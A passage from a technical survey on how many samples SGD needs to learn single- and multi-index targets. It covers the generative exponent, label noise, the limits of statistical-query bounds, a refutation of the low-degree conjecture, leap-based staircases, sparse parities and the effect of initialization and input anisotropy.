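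Averaging over the copies reduces the noise much more than the signal. Suppose the activation is He_4. Two copies have an alignment of about d^(−1/2), and their gradient coefficients on the same example have a correlation of about the cube of that, d^(−3/2). Averaging therefore shrinks the noise in the gradient by a factor of d^(3/4), but shrinks the signal at a random start by only d^(1/4). For d = 10,000 these factors are 1,000 and 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves a hundredfold. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so it falls by a factor of d, from d³ to d².

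This works only if the activation has no Hermite terms below degree g, because those terms would add noise but no signal. The user therefore has to know g but doesn't need to know f. Two steps on the same batch generally introduce lower-degree terms, so when g is above 2, Chen and colleagues instead relabel through a randomly chosen loss function.

The experiments used the target z² exp(−z²) and measured the average alignment of the eight best neurons for different dimensions d and numbers of examples n. The number of examples needed for a given alignment grew roughly like d². The theorem requires a lot of computation because it uses about d^(5/2) copies of each neuron, which means about d^(9/2) single-example gradients in total, or 10¹⁸ for d = 10,000.

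### What label noise adds

The generative exponent describes how the sample count grows with d and hides constants that can be very large when labels are noisy. Defilippis and colleagues study even functions f with labels

y = √S·f(z) + Gaussian noise of variance 1,

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. They define the *noise sensitivity exponent* β as the smallest whole number for which the average of f(z)^β·(z² − 1) is not zero. When S is small, an optimal iterative algorithm of the type used for phase retrieval needs n/d of order S^(−β) for weak recovery. The information in the data would suffice at n/d of order 1/S.

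Averaged over the noise, T(y) becomes a smooth function of √S·f(z), which we can expand in powers of √S·f(z) when S is small. The first power that correlates with z² − 1 is the β-th, so the signal has size S^(β/2) and the number of samples grows like S^(−β).

z² and He_4 both have g = 2, so both need on the order of d samples, but the exponent β is 1 for z² and 2 for He_4. With S = 0.01 and constants ignored, n/d is 100 for z² and 10,000 for He_4. The number of samples needed for z² is close to the information limit.

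For z²·exp(−z²), β is infinite, because every power of f is a relabelling and no relabelling of f correlates with z² − 1. The natural extension replaces z² − 1 with He_g. Defilippis and colleagues expect the threshold to be S^(−β)·d^(g/2) in that case, but they have not proved it. Here g = 4 and c_4 is not zero, so β would be 1 and the count would be d²/S.

### Do statistical-query bounds predict SGD?

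Statistical-query bounds are not theorems about SGD, and Barzilai and Shamir collect problems where the bounds predict the wrong cost.

One problem where statistical-query bounds predict too many samples is estimating the average of random d × d matrices with operator norm at most 1, up to a constant error in that norm. A 2019 result by Li and colleagues implies that a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks like a power of 1/d. Either way, the predicted number of samples is polynomial in d, but averaging about log d matrices is accurate enough, and SGD on a linear loss computes that average.

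In the *spiked Wigner model*, each sample is a d × d matrix v·vᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, and the task is to find the unit vector v. A bound by Dudeja and Hsu predicts that this takes about d² samples, but gradient methods need about d. These methods start near a saddle point, where the gradient is so small that an adversary can erase it, though the actual sampling noise does not.

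In the example from the section on the sine wave, SGD finds the one coordinate that equals the label in about log d steps, although the statistical-query bound is polynomial in d. Barzilai and Shamir trace this to a mismatch in geometry. The average of y·x/√d has length only 1/√d, and estimating an arbitrary vector to that precision takes about d samples. But each wrong coordinate agrees with the label only half the time, so with d = 1,000,000 and 40 examples, the chance that any wrong coordinate agrees every time is about one in a million.

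These examples are not equally strong evidence against the d^(g/2) bound. Damian and colleagues allow the algorithm any polynomial number of queries and infer the sample count from the tolerance alone, so finding one coordinate is easy, because d queries with constant tolerance are enough. The spiked Wigner bound concerns estimating the direction, whereas Damian and colleagues bound how hard it is to distinguish the data from the null model. They mention that a similar extra factor of d for estimation would be an artifact of the framework, because their own algorithm finds u with d^(g/2) samples. The bound still fails on the matrix example under either reading.

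All three predictions are too high. The statistical-query bound, by contrast, is too low for ordinary one-pass SGD on z²·exp(−z²). This target is bounded and has k = 4, so Barzilai and Shamir's direct bound applies to two-layer networks with the correlation loss and gives d³ up to logarithms. The d² figure describes what modified training can achieve and is a poor guide to plain SGD.

The bounds are a useful guide because they have agreed with results so far. In Gaussian single-index models with a fixed link function, known algorithms reach d^(g/2) for every g ≥ 2, and those that do better, mainly lattice methods, need labels that are almost free of noise. A lattice method might also find u from about d examples here, since each noise-free label of z²·exp(−z²) leaves only four possible values of u·x, but it would need extremely precise labels. Standard networks also fail on parities in experiments,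 as the bounds predict.

### The low-degree conjecture is false

Damian and colleagues extend their low-degree bound to all polynomial-time algorithms by assuming the *low-degree conjecture*, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018. In its standard form for graphs, the null model is a uniformly random graph on n vertices, and the planted distribution does not depend on how the vertices are numbered. If polynomials of degree slightly above log n have only a bounded advantage, then no polynomial-time test should reliably tell the two apart once random noise has replaced a fixed share of the edges.

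*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved this conjecture. Mao constructs planted random graphs in which every set of edges, up to a size that is a power of log n, looks exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials up to that degree have zero advantage. The edges come from low-degree polynomials evaluated at hidden points. A test can take part of the graph's adjacency matrix, add products of its rows as new rows, and compute the rank modulo 2. The columns are independent for a random graph but not for the planted one, because products of low-degree polynomials lie in a small space. The test still works at a small constant noise rate and takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

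Earlier results had weakened the conjecture. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted the version for algorithms with longer running times. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a noisy problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although low-degree predictions suggest it is exponentially hard. However, that problem lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires.

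Mao also extends his construction to Gaussian null models, so noise, symmetry and Gaussian data together are not enough to make low-degree bounds reliable. He concludes that a correct conjecture needs a further condition, which nobody has yet identified. His counterexample and several earlier ones rely on error-correcting codes. Other counterexamples have dependent entries under the null model, and in these the largest eigenvalue of a matrix reveals the planted distribution even with noise, although low-degree tests fail. None of these examples is a single-index model with noisy labels, so d² remains the best available prediction for efficient algorithms, but the general conjecture that implied it is now known to be false.

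Low-degree calculations still have a good record on other problems. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) lists planted clique, sparse principal component analysis and several others where the predictions match the points at which the best known algorithms fail. The paper also proves part of what the conjecture claimed. If a distribution over strings of n bits does not depend on the order of the bits, and low-degree polynomials cannot tell it from random bits, then no algorithm can tell them apart after noise is added, however long it runs. For Gaussian matrices, the paper rules out tests that count copies of one fixed small pattern, but not yet spectral methods.

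## Several hidden directions: staircase targets and parities

The targets so far depend on one hidden direction. A multi-index target depends on several, and SGD can find them one after another, so the total cost depends on how much each discovery helps with the next. Consider inputs whose d coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare the labels

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁x₂x₃.

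The hidden directions here are coordinate axes, and the learner does not know which three of the d coordinates matter. Any linear method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, needs on the order of d³ samples for either target. One-pass SGD on a two-layer network needs about d samples for the sum, known as a *staircase*, and about d² for the product alone. At d = 10,000, these are about 10,000 and 100 million samples.

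### How one coordinate exposes the next

Products of distinct coordinates serve the same purpose for ±1 inputs as Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian inputs. Every function of the inputs is a weighted sum of such products, and multiplying two different ones gives a function that averages to zero. No coordinate needs to appear twice in a product because x_i² = 1.

Under the correlation loss, the average push on the weight w_i of a neuron σ(w·x) is the average of y·x_i·σ′(w·x). When the label y is x₁x₂x₃, multiplying it by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, so the average push on w₁ is about w₂·w₃ times a constant that depends on σ. Every weight starts at about 1/√d, so this push starts at about 1/d, or 0.0001 for d = 10,000. The cubic z³ − 3z had the same weak signal, α², at a random start and needed the same d² samples.

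For the staircase, multiplying the label by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The 1 pushes w₁ with constant strength, so w₁ grows to order one within about d steps. Multiplying the label by x₂ gives x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃. The first term pushes w₂ with a strength of about w₁, which is 0.01 at the start and of order one after w₁ has grown. The push on w₃ contains a term of about w₁·w₂, which becomes large once both w₁ and w₂ are large. The three weights therefore grow in turn, each over about d steps.

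### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure this with a number called the *leap*. They write the target as a sum of products and consider every order of the products. For each order, they count the coordinates in each product that no earlier product contained, and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest such value over all orders.

The staircase has leap 1 because each product in the order x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ adds one new coordinate. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3 because it adds three coordinates at once. For ±1 inputs, the information exponent is the lowest degree among the target's products.

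| Target on ±1 inputs | Information exponent | Leap | Samples for one pass, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 1 | 2 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | d⁵ |

The last column is d^(max(leap − 1, 1)), which has been proved for some targets and is conjectured for the rest. Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the product of six coordinates lowers the number of steps from d⁵ to d², even though it makes the target more complicated.

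For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts each new coordinate by its Hermite degree. He_k(z₁) therefore has leap k, the same as its information exponent. The sum He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) + He₂(z₃) + He₃(z₁)·He₈(z₃) has leap 2, because SGD has already found z₁ and z₃ through their He₂ terms by the time the last term matters.

Gaussian inputs have no preferred axes, but the leap computed for a target can depend on the axes chosen. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap 1 in these coordinates, but its linear part reveals only the direction a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. With b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the target is √2·a + (a² − b²)/2, so b enters only through its square and the true leap is 2. For Gaussian inputs, the right measure is therefore a leap that does not depend on the choice of axes.

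### Leap 1: the merged staircase

The cleanest theorem concerns leap 1. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) defined this condition for ±1 inputs in *The merged-staircase property* and gave it that name. They study which targets a wide two-layer network can learn from a fixed multiple of d samples when trained in one pass on the squared loss, with batches of at most d examples.

As d grows, with a suitably small learning rate, this training approaches a limiting process that does not depend on d. The starting weights on the relevant coordinates are about 1/√d each, so they are zero in the limit. A target is learnable from order d samples only if, in the limiting process, the weights can move away from zero on every relevant coordinate.

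The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2. After w₁ has grown, the gradient on w₂ is proportional to w₃ and the gradient on w₃ is proportional to w₂. In the limit of infinite d, both weights start at zero, so they stay there. The same argument rules out learning any target without the merged-staircase property in this limit. At finite d, the two weights start near 1/√d and grow exponentially, as the alignment does for z², so a leap of 2 instead of 1 should increase the number of steps by a factor of only about log d.

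The converse holds for almost all coefficients, but not all. In the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, each product adds at most one coordinate. But the target stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, so each neuron ends up with w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. The network's output then has the same coefficient c on x₁x₃, x₁x₄, x₂x₃ and x₂x₄, while the target has coefficient 1 on x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and 0 on the other two. The squared error is at least 2(1 − c)² + 2c², which is at least 1, a quarter of the target's variance. A slight change to one coefficient breaks the symmetry.

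To prove sufficiency, Abbe and colleagues train the first layer and then the second. For general merged staircases, they use a polynomial activation of degree 2^(8P) for P relevant coordinates, about 17 million for P = 3. For plain staircases like the one above, a smooth activation with non-zero derivatives at zero is enough. In a simulation with d = 100, a network of 100 neurons with a shifted sigmoid, trained in the ordinary way, learned x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ in that order and stayed close to the limiting process throughout.

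### Larger leaps: from saddle to saddle

With larger leaps, the loss falls in stages. Suppose the network has already fitted x₁ in the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, leaving the error x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. The gradient with respect to w₂ is then about w₃·w₄·w₅, or d^(−3/2). Training is now near a *saddle*, a point where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss still falls in some direction. Training leaves the saddle slowly, then the loss drops quickly until training reaches the next saddle.

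Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, show this with a 300-neuron network trained at d = 100 on the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The target's leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. They describe the four stages as taking roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, which would be 10², 10⁶, 10⁶ and 10⁸ here. The plateaus are clear, but an experiment at one value of d cannot test the exponents. They also trained a five-layer residual network on a leap-3 target for d from 50 to 400, and the plateaus became more pronounced as d grew.

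The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotation-invariant random starting weights, trained by one-pass SGD on the squared loss. Under the conjecture, for all but a negligible set of coefficients, training takes d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) steps, and the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying by the d operations in each gradient gives the computing time, d^(max(leap, 2)), which is the paper's headline figure. At d = 10,000, this means 100 million samples and a trillion operations for x₁x₂x₃, and 10,000 samples and 100 million operations for the staircase.

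Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result. The inputs are Gaussian, the hidden directions are coordinate axes, and the target is a sum of nested products in which every leap is at least 2. They train the first layer alone, with output weights so small that the network's prediction is negligible. The error therefore does not shrink during this phase, and the first-layer weights would keep growing after finding their coordinates, so a projection after each update caps them. Under these conditions, SGD finds all the coordinates in d^(D−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the largest leap. The proof that the second layer then fits the target covers only products without higher Hermite degrees and requires a suitable activation.

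In the simulations, SGD with a constant learning rate seems to learn a leap of size s in about d^(s−1) steps, which the theorem does not explain. The largest leap, of size D, requires a learning rate of about d^(−D/2), and at that fixed rate a smaller leap should take d^((s+D)/2 − 1) steps. For s = 2 and D = 4, that is d² steps instead of d. Lowering the learning rate during the run gives the faster times when the leaps increase in size. Abbe and colleagues suspect that training both layers together somehow keeps the noise down in the simulations.

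The same paper gives lower bounds for correlational statistical-query algorithms, whose complexity grows at least like d^leap for ±1 inputs and d^(leap/2) for Gaussian inputs. Like the other statistical-query bounds, these support the conjecture but don't prove that one-pass SGD needs this many steps.

### The information exponent describes the first discovery

The target tanh(z₁) + tanh(z₁)·tanh(z₂)·tanh(z₃)·tanh(z₄) on Gaussian inputs has information exponent 1 because of its first term, so the lower bound that Barzilai and Shamir prove for ordinary SGD is only of order d. But the target's leap is 3, for which the conjecture gives d².

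Both can be right, because the proof of the bound tracks the largest cosine between the row space of the first layer and the task subspace. This cosine is close to 1 as soon as the network has found the first direction, so the bound no longer limits how fast the network can find the other three. To count all the steps, one has to recompute the exponent each time the network finds a direction, treating the directions already found as known.

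The two counts agree when SGD cannot find any of the directions separately, as in the products φ(u₁·x)·φ(u₂·x)···φ(u_p·x) from the section on ordinary SGD. If φ has a non-zero average slope, as tanh does, Barzilai and Shamir give k = p for these products and a lower bound of order d^(max(p−1, 1)), up to logarithms. The bounded counterpart of the cubic from that section, sin z − 2.24·sin 2z, has information exponent 3, so a product of p such factors has k = 3p and a lower bound of order d^(3p−1).

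A lower product inside a higher one brings the cost back down. The five-layer network of Abbe and colleagues also learned

2·tanh(z₁)·tanh(z₂) + 5·tanh(z₁)·tanh(z₂)·tanh(z₃)·tanh(z₄)·tanh(z₅)

at d = 50. Here k = 2 and the leap is 3. The loss stayed flat briefly, fell when the network found the first two coordinates, and then stayed flat for longer before it found the other three.

### Parities on a few coordinates

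A parity on k coordinates is a product like x₁x₂x₃, so its information exponent and its leap are both k. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, about 40 noise-free examples are enough to identify the right subset of coordinates, since there are about 1.7·10¹¹ possible subsets and each label carries at most one bit. But trying every subset takes about d^k operations. Statistical-query algorithms also need on the order of d^k queries when the noise is constant, because a guess with two of the three coordinates right correlates with the labels no better than a guess with none right.

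In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary networks come to this limit. They trained fifteen network configurations, from a single sine neuron to 1,000 ReLU neurons, on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 out of d = 10, 20 or 30 inputs. For every combination and every batch size from 1 to 1,024, SGD reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 runs at one of four learning rates. It needed at most 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew as a power of d with an exponent proportional to k. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

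In nearly all configurations the error stayed at chance for most of the run and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD wanders until it happens on the right subset. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times, so the starting weights mattered more than which examples were drawn.

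The weights make steady progress during the plateau. For a parity on k coordinates, the average gradient has size about d^(−(k−1)/2) on a relevant weight and d^(−(k+1)/2) on an irrelevant one. With d = 30 and k = 3, these are 1/30 and 1/900. The relevant weights therefore grow faster from the start, but the neuron's correlation with the label is roughly their product. If three weights grow from 0.01 to 0.1, the correlation rises from a millionth to a thousandth, and both values are too small to show up in the error.

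The measured power law holds only for small problems. The exponent got worse for larger d, and the main grid had at most 30 inputs, so the experiments give little evidence about the limit of large d. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of width about 2^k learns the parity in a number of steps that does not grow with d, but with batches of size d^(O(k)). *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) makes the batch size precise for sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. With batches of about d^(k−1) fresh examples, sign SGD needs on the order of k·log d steps. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, that is about 28 steps on 100 million examples each, ignoring constants. The total number of examples matches the d^(k−1) of one-pass SGD up to logarithms, and multiplying it by the d coordinates of each gradient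 gives the d^k of the statistical-query bound.

### The generative leap

Transforming the labels reduces the number of samples needed for the cubic target to about d, but it does not help with a parity. A parity's labels take only two values, so any function of them is a multiple of the label plus a constant. Transforming the labels does help with the Gaussian product z₁z₂z₃. Squaring its labels gives z₁²z₂²z₃², and the average of this times z₁² − 1 is 3 − 1 = 2. The squared labels therefore reveal all three directions at degree 2, although the product has leap 3.

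*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines an exponent that allows for such transformations. Once a learner has found some of the directions, it may apply any function to the label and the found coordinates together. The difficulty of the next step is the smallest degree at which some such function correlates with a polynomial in the missing coordinates. The *generative leap* is the largest such degree over all steps. With one hidden direction it equals the generative exponent, so g can denote both.

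Their lower and upper bounds match in the power of d. For the lower bound, the learner receives all directions up to the hardest step for free and only has to detect whether another one exists. Polynomial tests of degree up to about (log d)² fail if the number of samples is smaller than d^(g/2) by any fixed power of d. For the upper bound, an efficient algorithm finds the whole task subspace to accuracy ε from

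d^(g/2)/ε + d/ε²

samples, up to a constant that depends on the target.

The partial trace fails for several perpendicular directions, so the algorithm replaces it. For the Gaussian parity sign(z₁z₂z₃), the array of averages y·x_i·x_j·x_l has signal only where the three indices belong to different hidden directions, so summing over equal indices gives zero. The algorithm instead turns the degree-g array of each example into a matrix with d rows and d^(g−1) columns, multiplies the matrices of two different examples, and adds up the results over all pairs. It gives a pair more weight when the two labels are closer, so the learner doesn't have to choose a transformation of the label. The leading eigenvectors of the sum span the next set of directions. The algorithm then appends the coordinates along these directions to the label and repeats the procedure with fresh data.

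The sum leaves out pairs of an example with itself. Including them would add a large noise matrix, and the method would then need about d^((2g−1)/3) samples. For g = 4 and d = 10,000, that is 2 billion instead of 100 million.

Damian and colleagues compute g for several families. The Gaussian parity of r perpendicular directions has g = r, which gives a new result of d^(r/2) samples. Polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks of any depth all have g of at most 2, so order d samples suffice. Any fixed non-constant function of a few directions also has g of at most 2 after those directions are mixed by almost every linear map.

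The constants behind "almost every" can be large. If two of the three directions in a Gaussian parity have a cosine of 0.01 instead of being orthogonal, the average of y·x is no longer zero. It points along the third direction with length about 0.005, so averaging finds that direction from roughly 40,000·d samples. This is fewer than d^(3/2) only when d is above a billion. Constants can also grow with the number of directions. For the target z₁² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z₁z₂···z_r), the squares reveal the subspace of the first r − 1 directions but not the individual axes, and the parity is useless until the learner knows them. Damian and colleagues conjecture that learning this target takes at least d·exp(r) samples.

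### What spectral methods reach

The simplest spectral method for several directions averages y·(x·xᵀ − I) over the data and takes the leading eigenvectors. Bruna and Hsu describe it under the name principal Hessian directions, because the expected matrix is the target's average Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives. On the Gaussian staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, only the middle term has a non-zero average second derivative. The method therefore finds z₁ and z₂ but misses z₃, and finding z₃ requires a second round that uses the first two coordinates.

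For problems where one round is enough, Krzakala and colleagues proved how many samples per dimension a spectral method needs before its estimate overlaps with the hidden subspace at all. Older methods weighted each example by a number T(y). Defilippis and colleagues proposed using a small symmetric matrix, so that one label can give different directions different weights, and predicted the sample requirement that was then proved. With the best choice of matrices, the method reaches the threshold already known for approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm for Gaussian data, without the slightly informative start that the earlier analysis assumed. Matrix weights help when the label carries information about different directions that no single set of axes can separate. The theorem guarantees some overlap with the subspace, but not full recovery.

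A fixed kernel can also reveal the subspace, but it needs more samples. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fit a kernel regression to ±1 inputs, compute the gradient g_i of the fitted function at each example, and take the leading eigenvectors of the average of g_i·g_iᵀ. If the part of the target up to degree p involves every hidden direction, slightly more than d^p samples are enough to recover the subspace. The regression needs about d^q samples to predict accurately, where q is the full degree. For p = 2 and q = 6, that means slightly more than d² samples for the subspace and about d⁶ for accurate predictions. The theorem requires hidden directions that spread over many input coordinates, so it excludes x₁x₂x₃.

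### Sums of many neurons

The loss falls in visible steps when the target has a few hidden directions, and also when it has many of equal weight. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the target σ(u₁·x) + … + σ(u_r·x) with perpendicular directions, Gaussian inputs and an even activation such as |z|. They train a two-layer network on a fixed data set with the squared loss, using a slightly modified gradient flow and starting weights of ordinary size.

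The network fits the Hermite components in order of degree. It fits the mean first, then the degree-2 part, which reveals the subspace, and then the higher degrees, which separate the individual directions. In the time units of the flow, these three stages end at about 1/r, 1 and r, up to logarithms. For σ(z) = |z| and r = 20, half the average squared label is 131. Fitting the mean reduces this to 3.6, and fitting the degree-2 part reduces it to 0.45. Almost all of the drop in the loss therefore comes before the network has found any individual direction.

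Earlier analyses mostly used tiny starting weights, which keep the network's output negligible for a long time, so each neuron grows independently. Zhou and colleagues find that neurons compete when the starting weights are of ordinary size. After the network has fitted the mean, the total squared length of the weights is nearly fixed, so neurons can grow in useful directions only as others shrink. The proof needs at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ samples, which Zhou and colleagues do not consider optimal. Plain gradient descent with d = 100, 20 directions, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples went through the same stages.

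When the hidden directions have unequal weights, the separate drops in the loss merge into a curve. Suppose the target is a sum of a_j·σ(u_j·x), where the directions u_j are perpendicular and a_j = j^(−β). Suppose also that the activation σ has information exponent k above 2. Zhou and colleagues credit Ren and colleagues (2025) with a precise analysis of one-pass SGD for k above 2, starting from small initial weights. In that regime neurons hardly interact early in training, and a rough calculation gives the shape of the loss curve.

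A neuron heading for u_j feels a drift of about η·a_j·α^(k−1), which is the single-index drift times a_j. It therefore finds u_j after about

d^((k−2)/2)/(η·a_j)

steps, a time proportional to j^β. Each missing direction adds a_j² to the loss, because the directions are perpendicular. If T₁ is the time for the first direction, SGD has found about (t/T₁)^(1/β) directions after t steps. Adding up the squares of the remaining weights gives a loss proportional to

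t^(−(2β−1)/β)

for β above 1/2. With β = 1 and very many directions, the numbers are:

| Steps | Directions found | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1 | 39% |
| 10·T₁ | 10 | 5.8% |
| 100·T₁ | 100 | 0.6% |

Each individual discovery is still abrupt. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, a neuron spends 99% of its search with an alignment below 0.1. But the tenth direction is found at 10·T₁ and the eleventh at 11·T₁, and by the hundredth, a single drop lasts as long as the gap between discoveries. The sum of the drops is then a smooth power law.

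The calculation above keeps the learning rate η fixed, and the exponent changes if η is tuned to the number of samples n. A weaker direction gives a weaker signal against the same noise, so the largest safe learning rate for finding u_j shrinks in proportion to a_j, and the samples needed grow like d^(k−1)/a_j². With the best η for each n, the final loss falls only like n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). For β = 1, halving the loss then takes four times as much data, whereas within a single run at fixed η it takes twice as many steps.

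## Starting weights and inputs that already favour the hidden direction

One-pass SGD uses most of its data on the first small gains in alignment, so a better start would save much of that data. Extra neurons barely improve the start, but earlier training can, and so can inputs that vary more along the hidden direction u than in other directions.

### The best of many random neurons

Each neuron in a wide network starts in its own random direction. The alignments are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of m such values is about

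√(2·log m/d).

For d = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, the best neuron's starting overlap α₀ is 0.053, about five times the typical 0.01. By the formula d·α₀^(−2(k−2)) from the section on the cubic target, this neuron needs 3.6 million samples for the cubic instead of 100 million, if the learning rate is also five times higher. For k = 4, it needs about 760 times fewer samples.

These savings are powers of 2·log m. If the width is a power of d, they are powers of log d, and the exponent k − 1 stays the same. A trillion neurons would raise the best alignment only to 0.074, and starting at 0.5 would take about 10^625 neurons. Adding neurons also increases the computation, because each neuron needs its own gradient on every example. With a million neurons, the total work for the cubic is about 36,000 times that of a single neuron. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for two-layer networks also depends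 on the width only through logarithms.

For z², the starting alignment enters the sample count only through a logarithm, so the best random neuron gains even less. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, calculated the effect of width on this target exactly in the limit of large d. Their network averages the outputs (w_i·x)² of p neurons, and they train it with one-pass spherical SGD on the squared loss. The labels contain noise of variance Δ. At the best learning rate, removing a small share T of the initial excess loss takes about

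- (12 + Δ)/4·d·log(Td) samples for one neuron,
- (2 + Δ)/4·d·log(Td/2) samples for infinitely many.

With d = 10,000, T = 0.1 and no noise, the two sample counts are 207,000 and 31,000. Apart from the change inside the logarithm, increasing the width reduces the number of samples by at most a factor of 6, and ten neurons already reduce it by a factor of 5.3. With Δ = 10, the largest possible reduction falls to a factor of 1.8.

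The numbers 12 and 2 measure the noise in the gradient. A neuron's gradient coefficient is proportional to the prediction error times w·x. With one neuron, the prediction is (w·x)², so the error is largest when w·x is large, and the average square of the product is 12. With many random neurons, the prediction is an average that is close to 1 for every input, and the average square falls to 2.

Training the output weights as well did not noticeably change the escape time in simulations with d = 1,000 and 20 or 50 neurons. Arnaboldi and colleagues also found that randomness in the SGD updates does not speed up the escape. It makes individual runs differ, but a calculation from the average drift still predicts the typical escape time well.

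### A start from earlier training

Suppose a neuron has learned a task with hidden direction u′, and a new task uses the same inputs but labels that depend on u. If u′ and u have a cosine of 0.5, the neuron starts the new task with an alignment of about 0.5. *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) analyzes such starts for one-pass SGD. Up to logarithms, its theorem gives the same sample count as the formula d·α₀^(−2(k−2)). If the starting alignment does not shrink as d grows, slightly more than d samples are enough for any k.

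The earlier task may be much easier than the new one. If the earlier task has exponent k = 1, learning it takes about d samples, and the new task then takes about d more, even if its own exponent is 5. The linear term in a staircase target helps in the same way, but in that case SGD learns both parts from the same labels.

Pre-training can also work without labels if the inputs vary more along some direction θ than along the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates the direction of largest variance, and SGD can start from that estimate. Jones-McCormick and colleagues compare this start with a random one. PCA needs little data. If the variance along θ is twice the variance elsewhere, a standard formula from random matrix theory gives a cosine of about 0.77 between the PCA estimate and θ after 4d inputs. If θ has a cosine of 0.5 with u, the neuron then starts with a cosine of about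 0.39 with u, up to sign.

The benefit depends entirely on the cosine between θ and u. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses this cosine to measure how well pre-training supports a later task, in a model where a strong learner trains on a weaker one's labels. If θ is unrelated to the task, its cosine with u is around 1/√d, and PCA gives no better start than a random one.

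### When a stretched direction helps SGD

When inputs vary more in some directions than others, SGD can benefit from this without a separate pre-training stage. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study Gaussian inputs with variance 1 along θ and 1/(1 + κ) in every other direction. The label is a function of u·x after u·x is rescaled to variance 1. They motivate this set-up with the common observation in statistics that high-variance directions are often good predictors.

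With uneven inputs, the cosine between w and u no longer determines how well a neuron can predict the label. The relevant quantity is the correlation m between w·x and u·x, which equals α when all variances are the same. For d = 10,000 and κ = 99, so that the variance along θ is a hundred times the variance elsewhere, a random w has the following typical correlation:

| Cosine between θ and u | Typical starting correlation m |
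|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.01 |

A random starting weight vector w has only a small component along θ, the direction in which the inputs are stretched, but the stretched inputs magnify that component. The stretch helps SGD find the hidden direction u once its strength κ times the cosine of the angle between θ and u is well above 1, so a strong stretch can help even when θ points in a rather different direction from u.

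### How the sphere can trap the neuron

A better starting correlation does not guarantee that training succeeds. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues consider the most favourable case, θ = u, and train a ReLU neuron on the squared loss with gradient flow that keeps w at length 1. The flow uses the exact population gradient, so there is no sampling noise. For k > 2 and κ between a constant and about d^((k−2)/(k−1)), they prove that the alignment stays of order 1/√d forever, with probability at least 0.99 over the random start.

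The cause is the squared prediction in the loss. As w turns towards u, the neuron's predictions grow, with the variance of w·x rising from about 0.01 to 1 in the example with κ = 99. The neuron can't compensate by shortening its weights because w must stay on the sphere. The squared prediction therefore pushes w back towards the equator with a force of about α/2, while the pull from the labels is proportional to α^(k−1).

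When κ = 99 and the labels are a degree-4 Hermite polynomial with the sign that suits ReLU, the push away from u at α = 0.01 is about 0.005, while the pull towards it is about 0.0003. The pull is stronger only if κ is above the theorem's limit, which is about 460 for k = 4, ignoring constants. This trap does not exist when the variance is equal in all directions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues remove the trap by dividing w·x by its standard deviation before applying the activation. Batch normalization does much the same in practical networks, using a standard deviation estimated from each batch. The size of the predictions then no longer depends on the direction of w. The population loss has the same form as in the first section, with m in place of α, and training benefits fully from the higher starting correlation.

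The result is for gradient flow on a fixed data set, where the known guarantee for inputs spread evenly in all directions is about d^k samples. If the stretch is weak or poorly aligned with u, the requirement stays at d^k. A strong, well-aligned stretch lowers it to slightly more than d³ for any k. Also multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance, which is called *preconditioning*, lowers it to slightly more than d.

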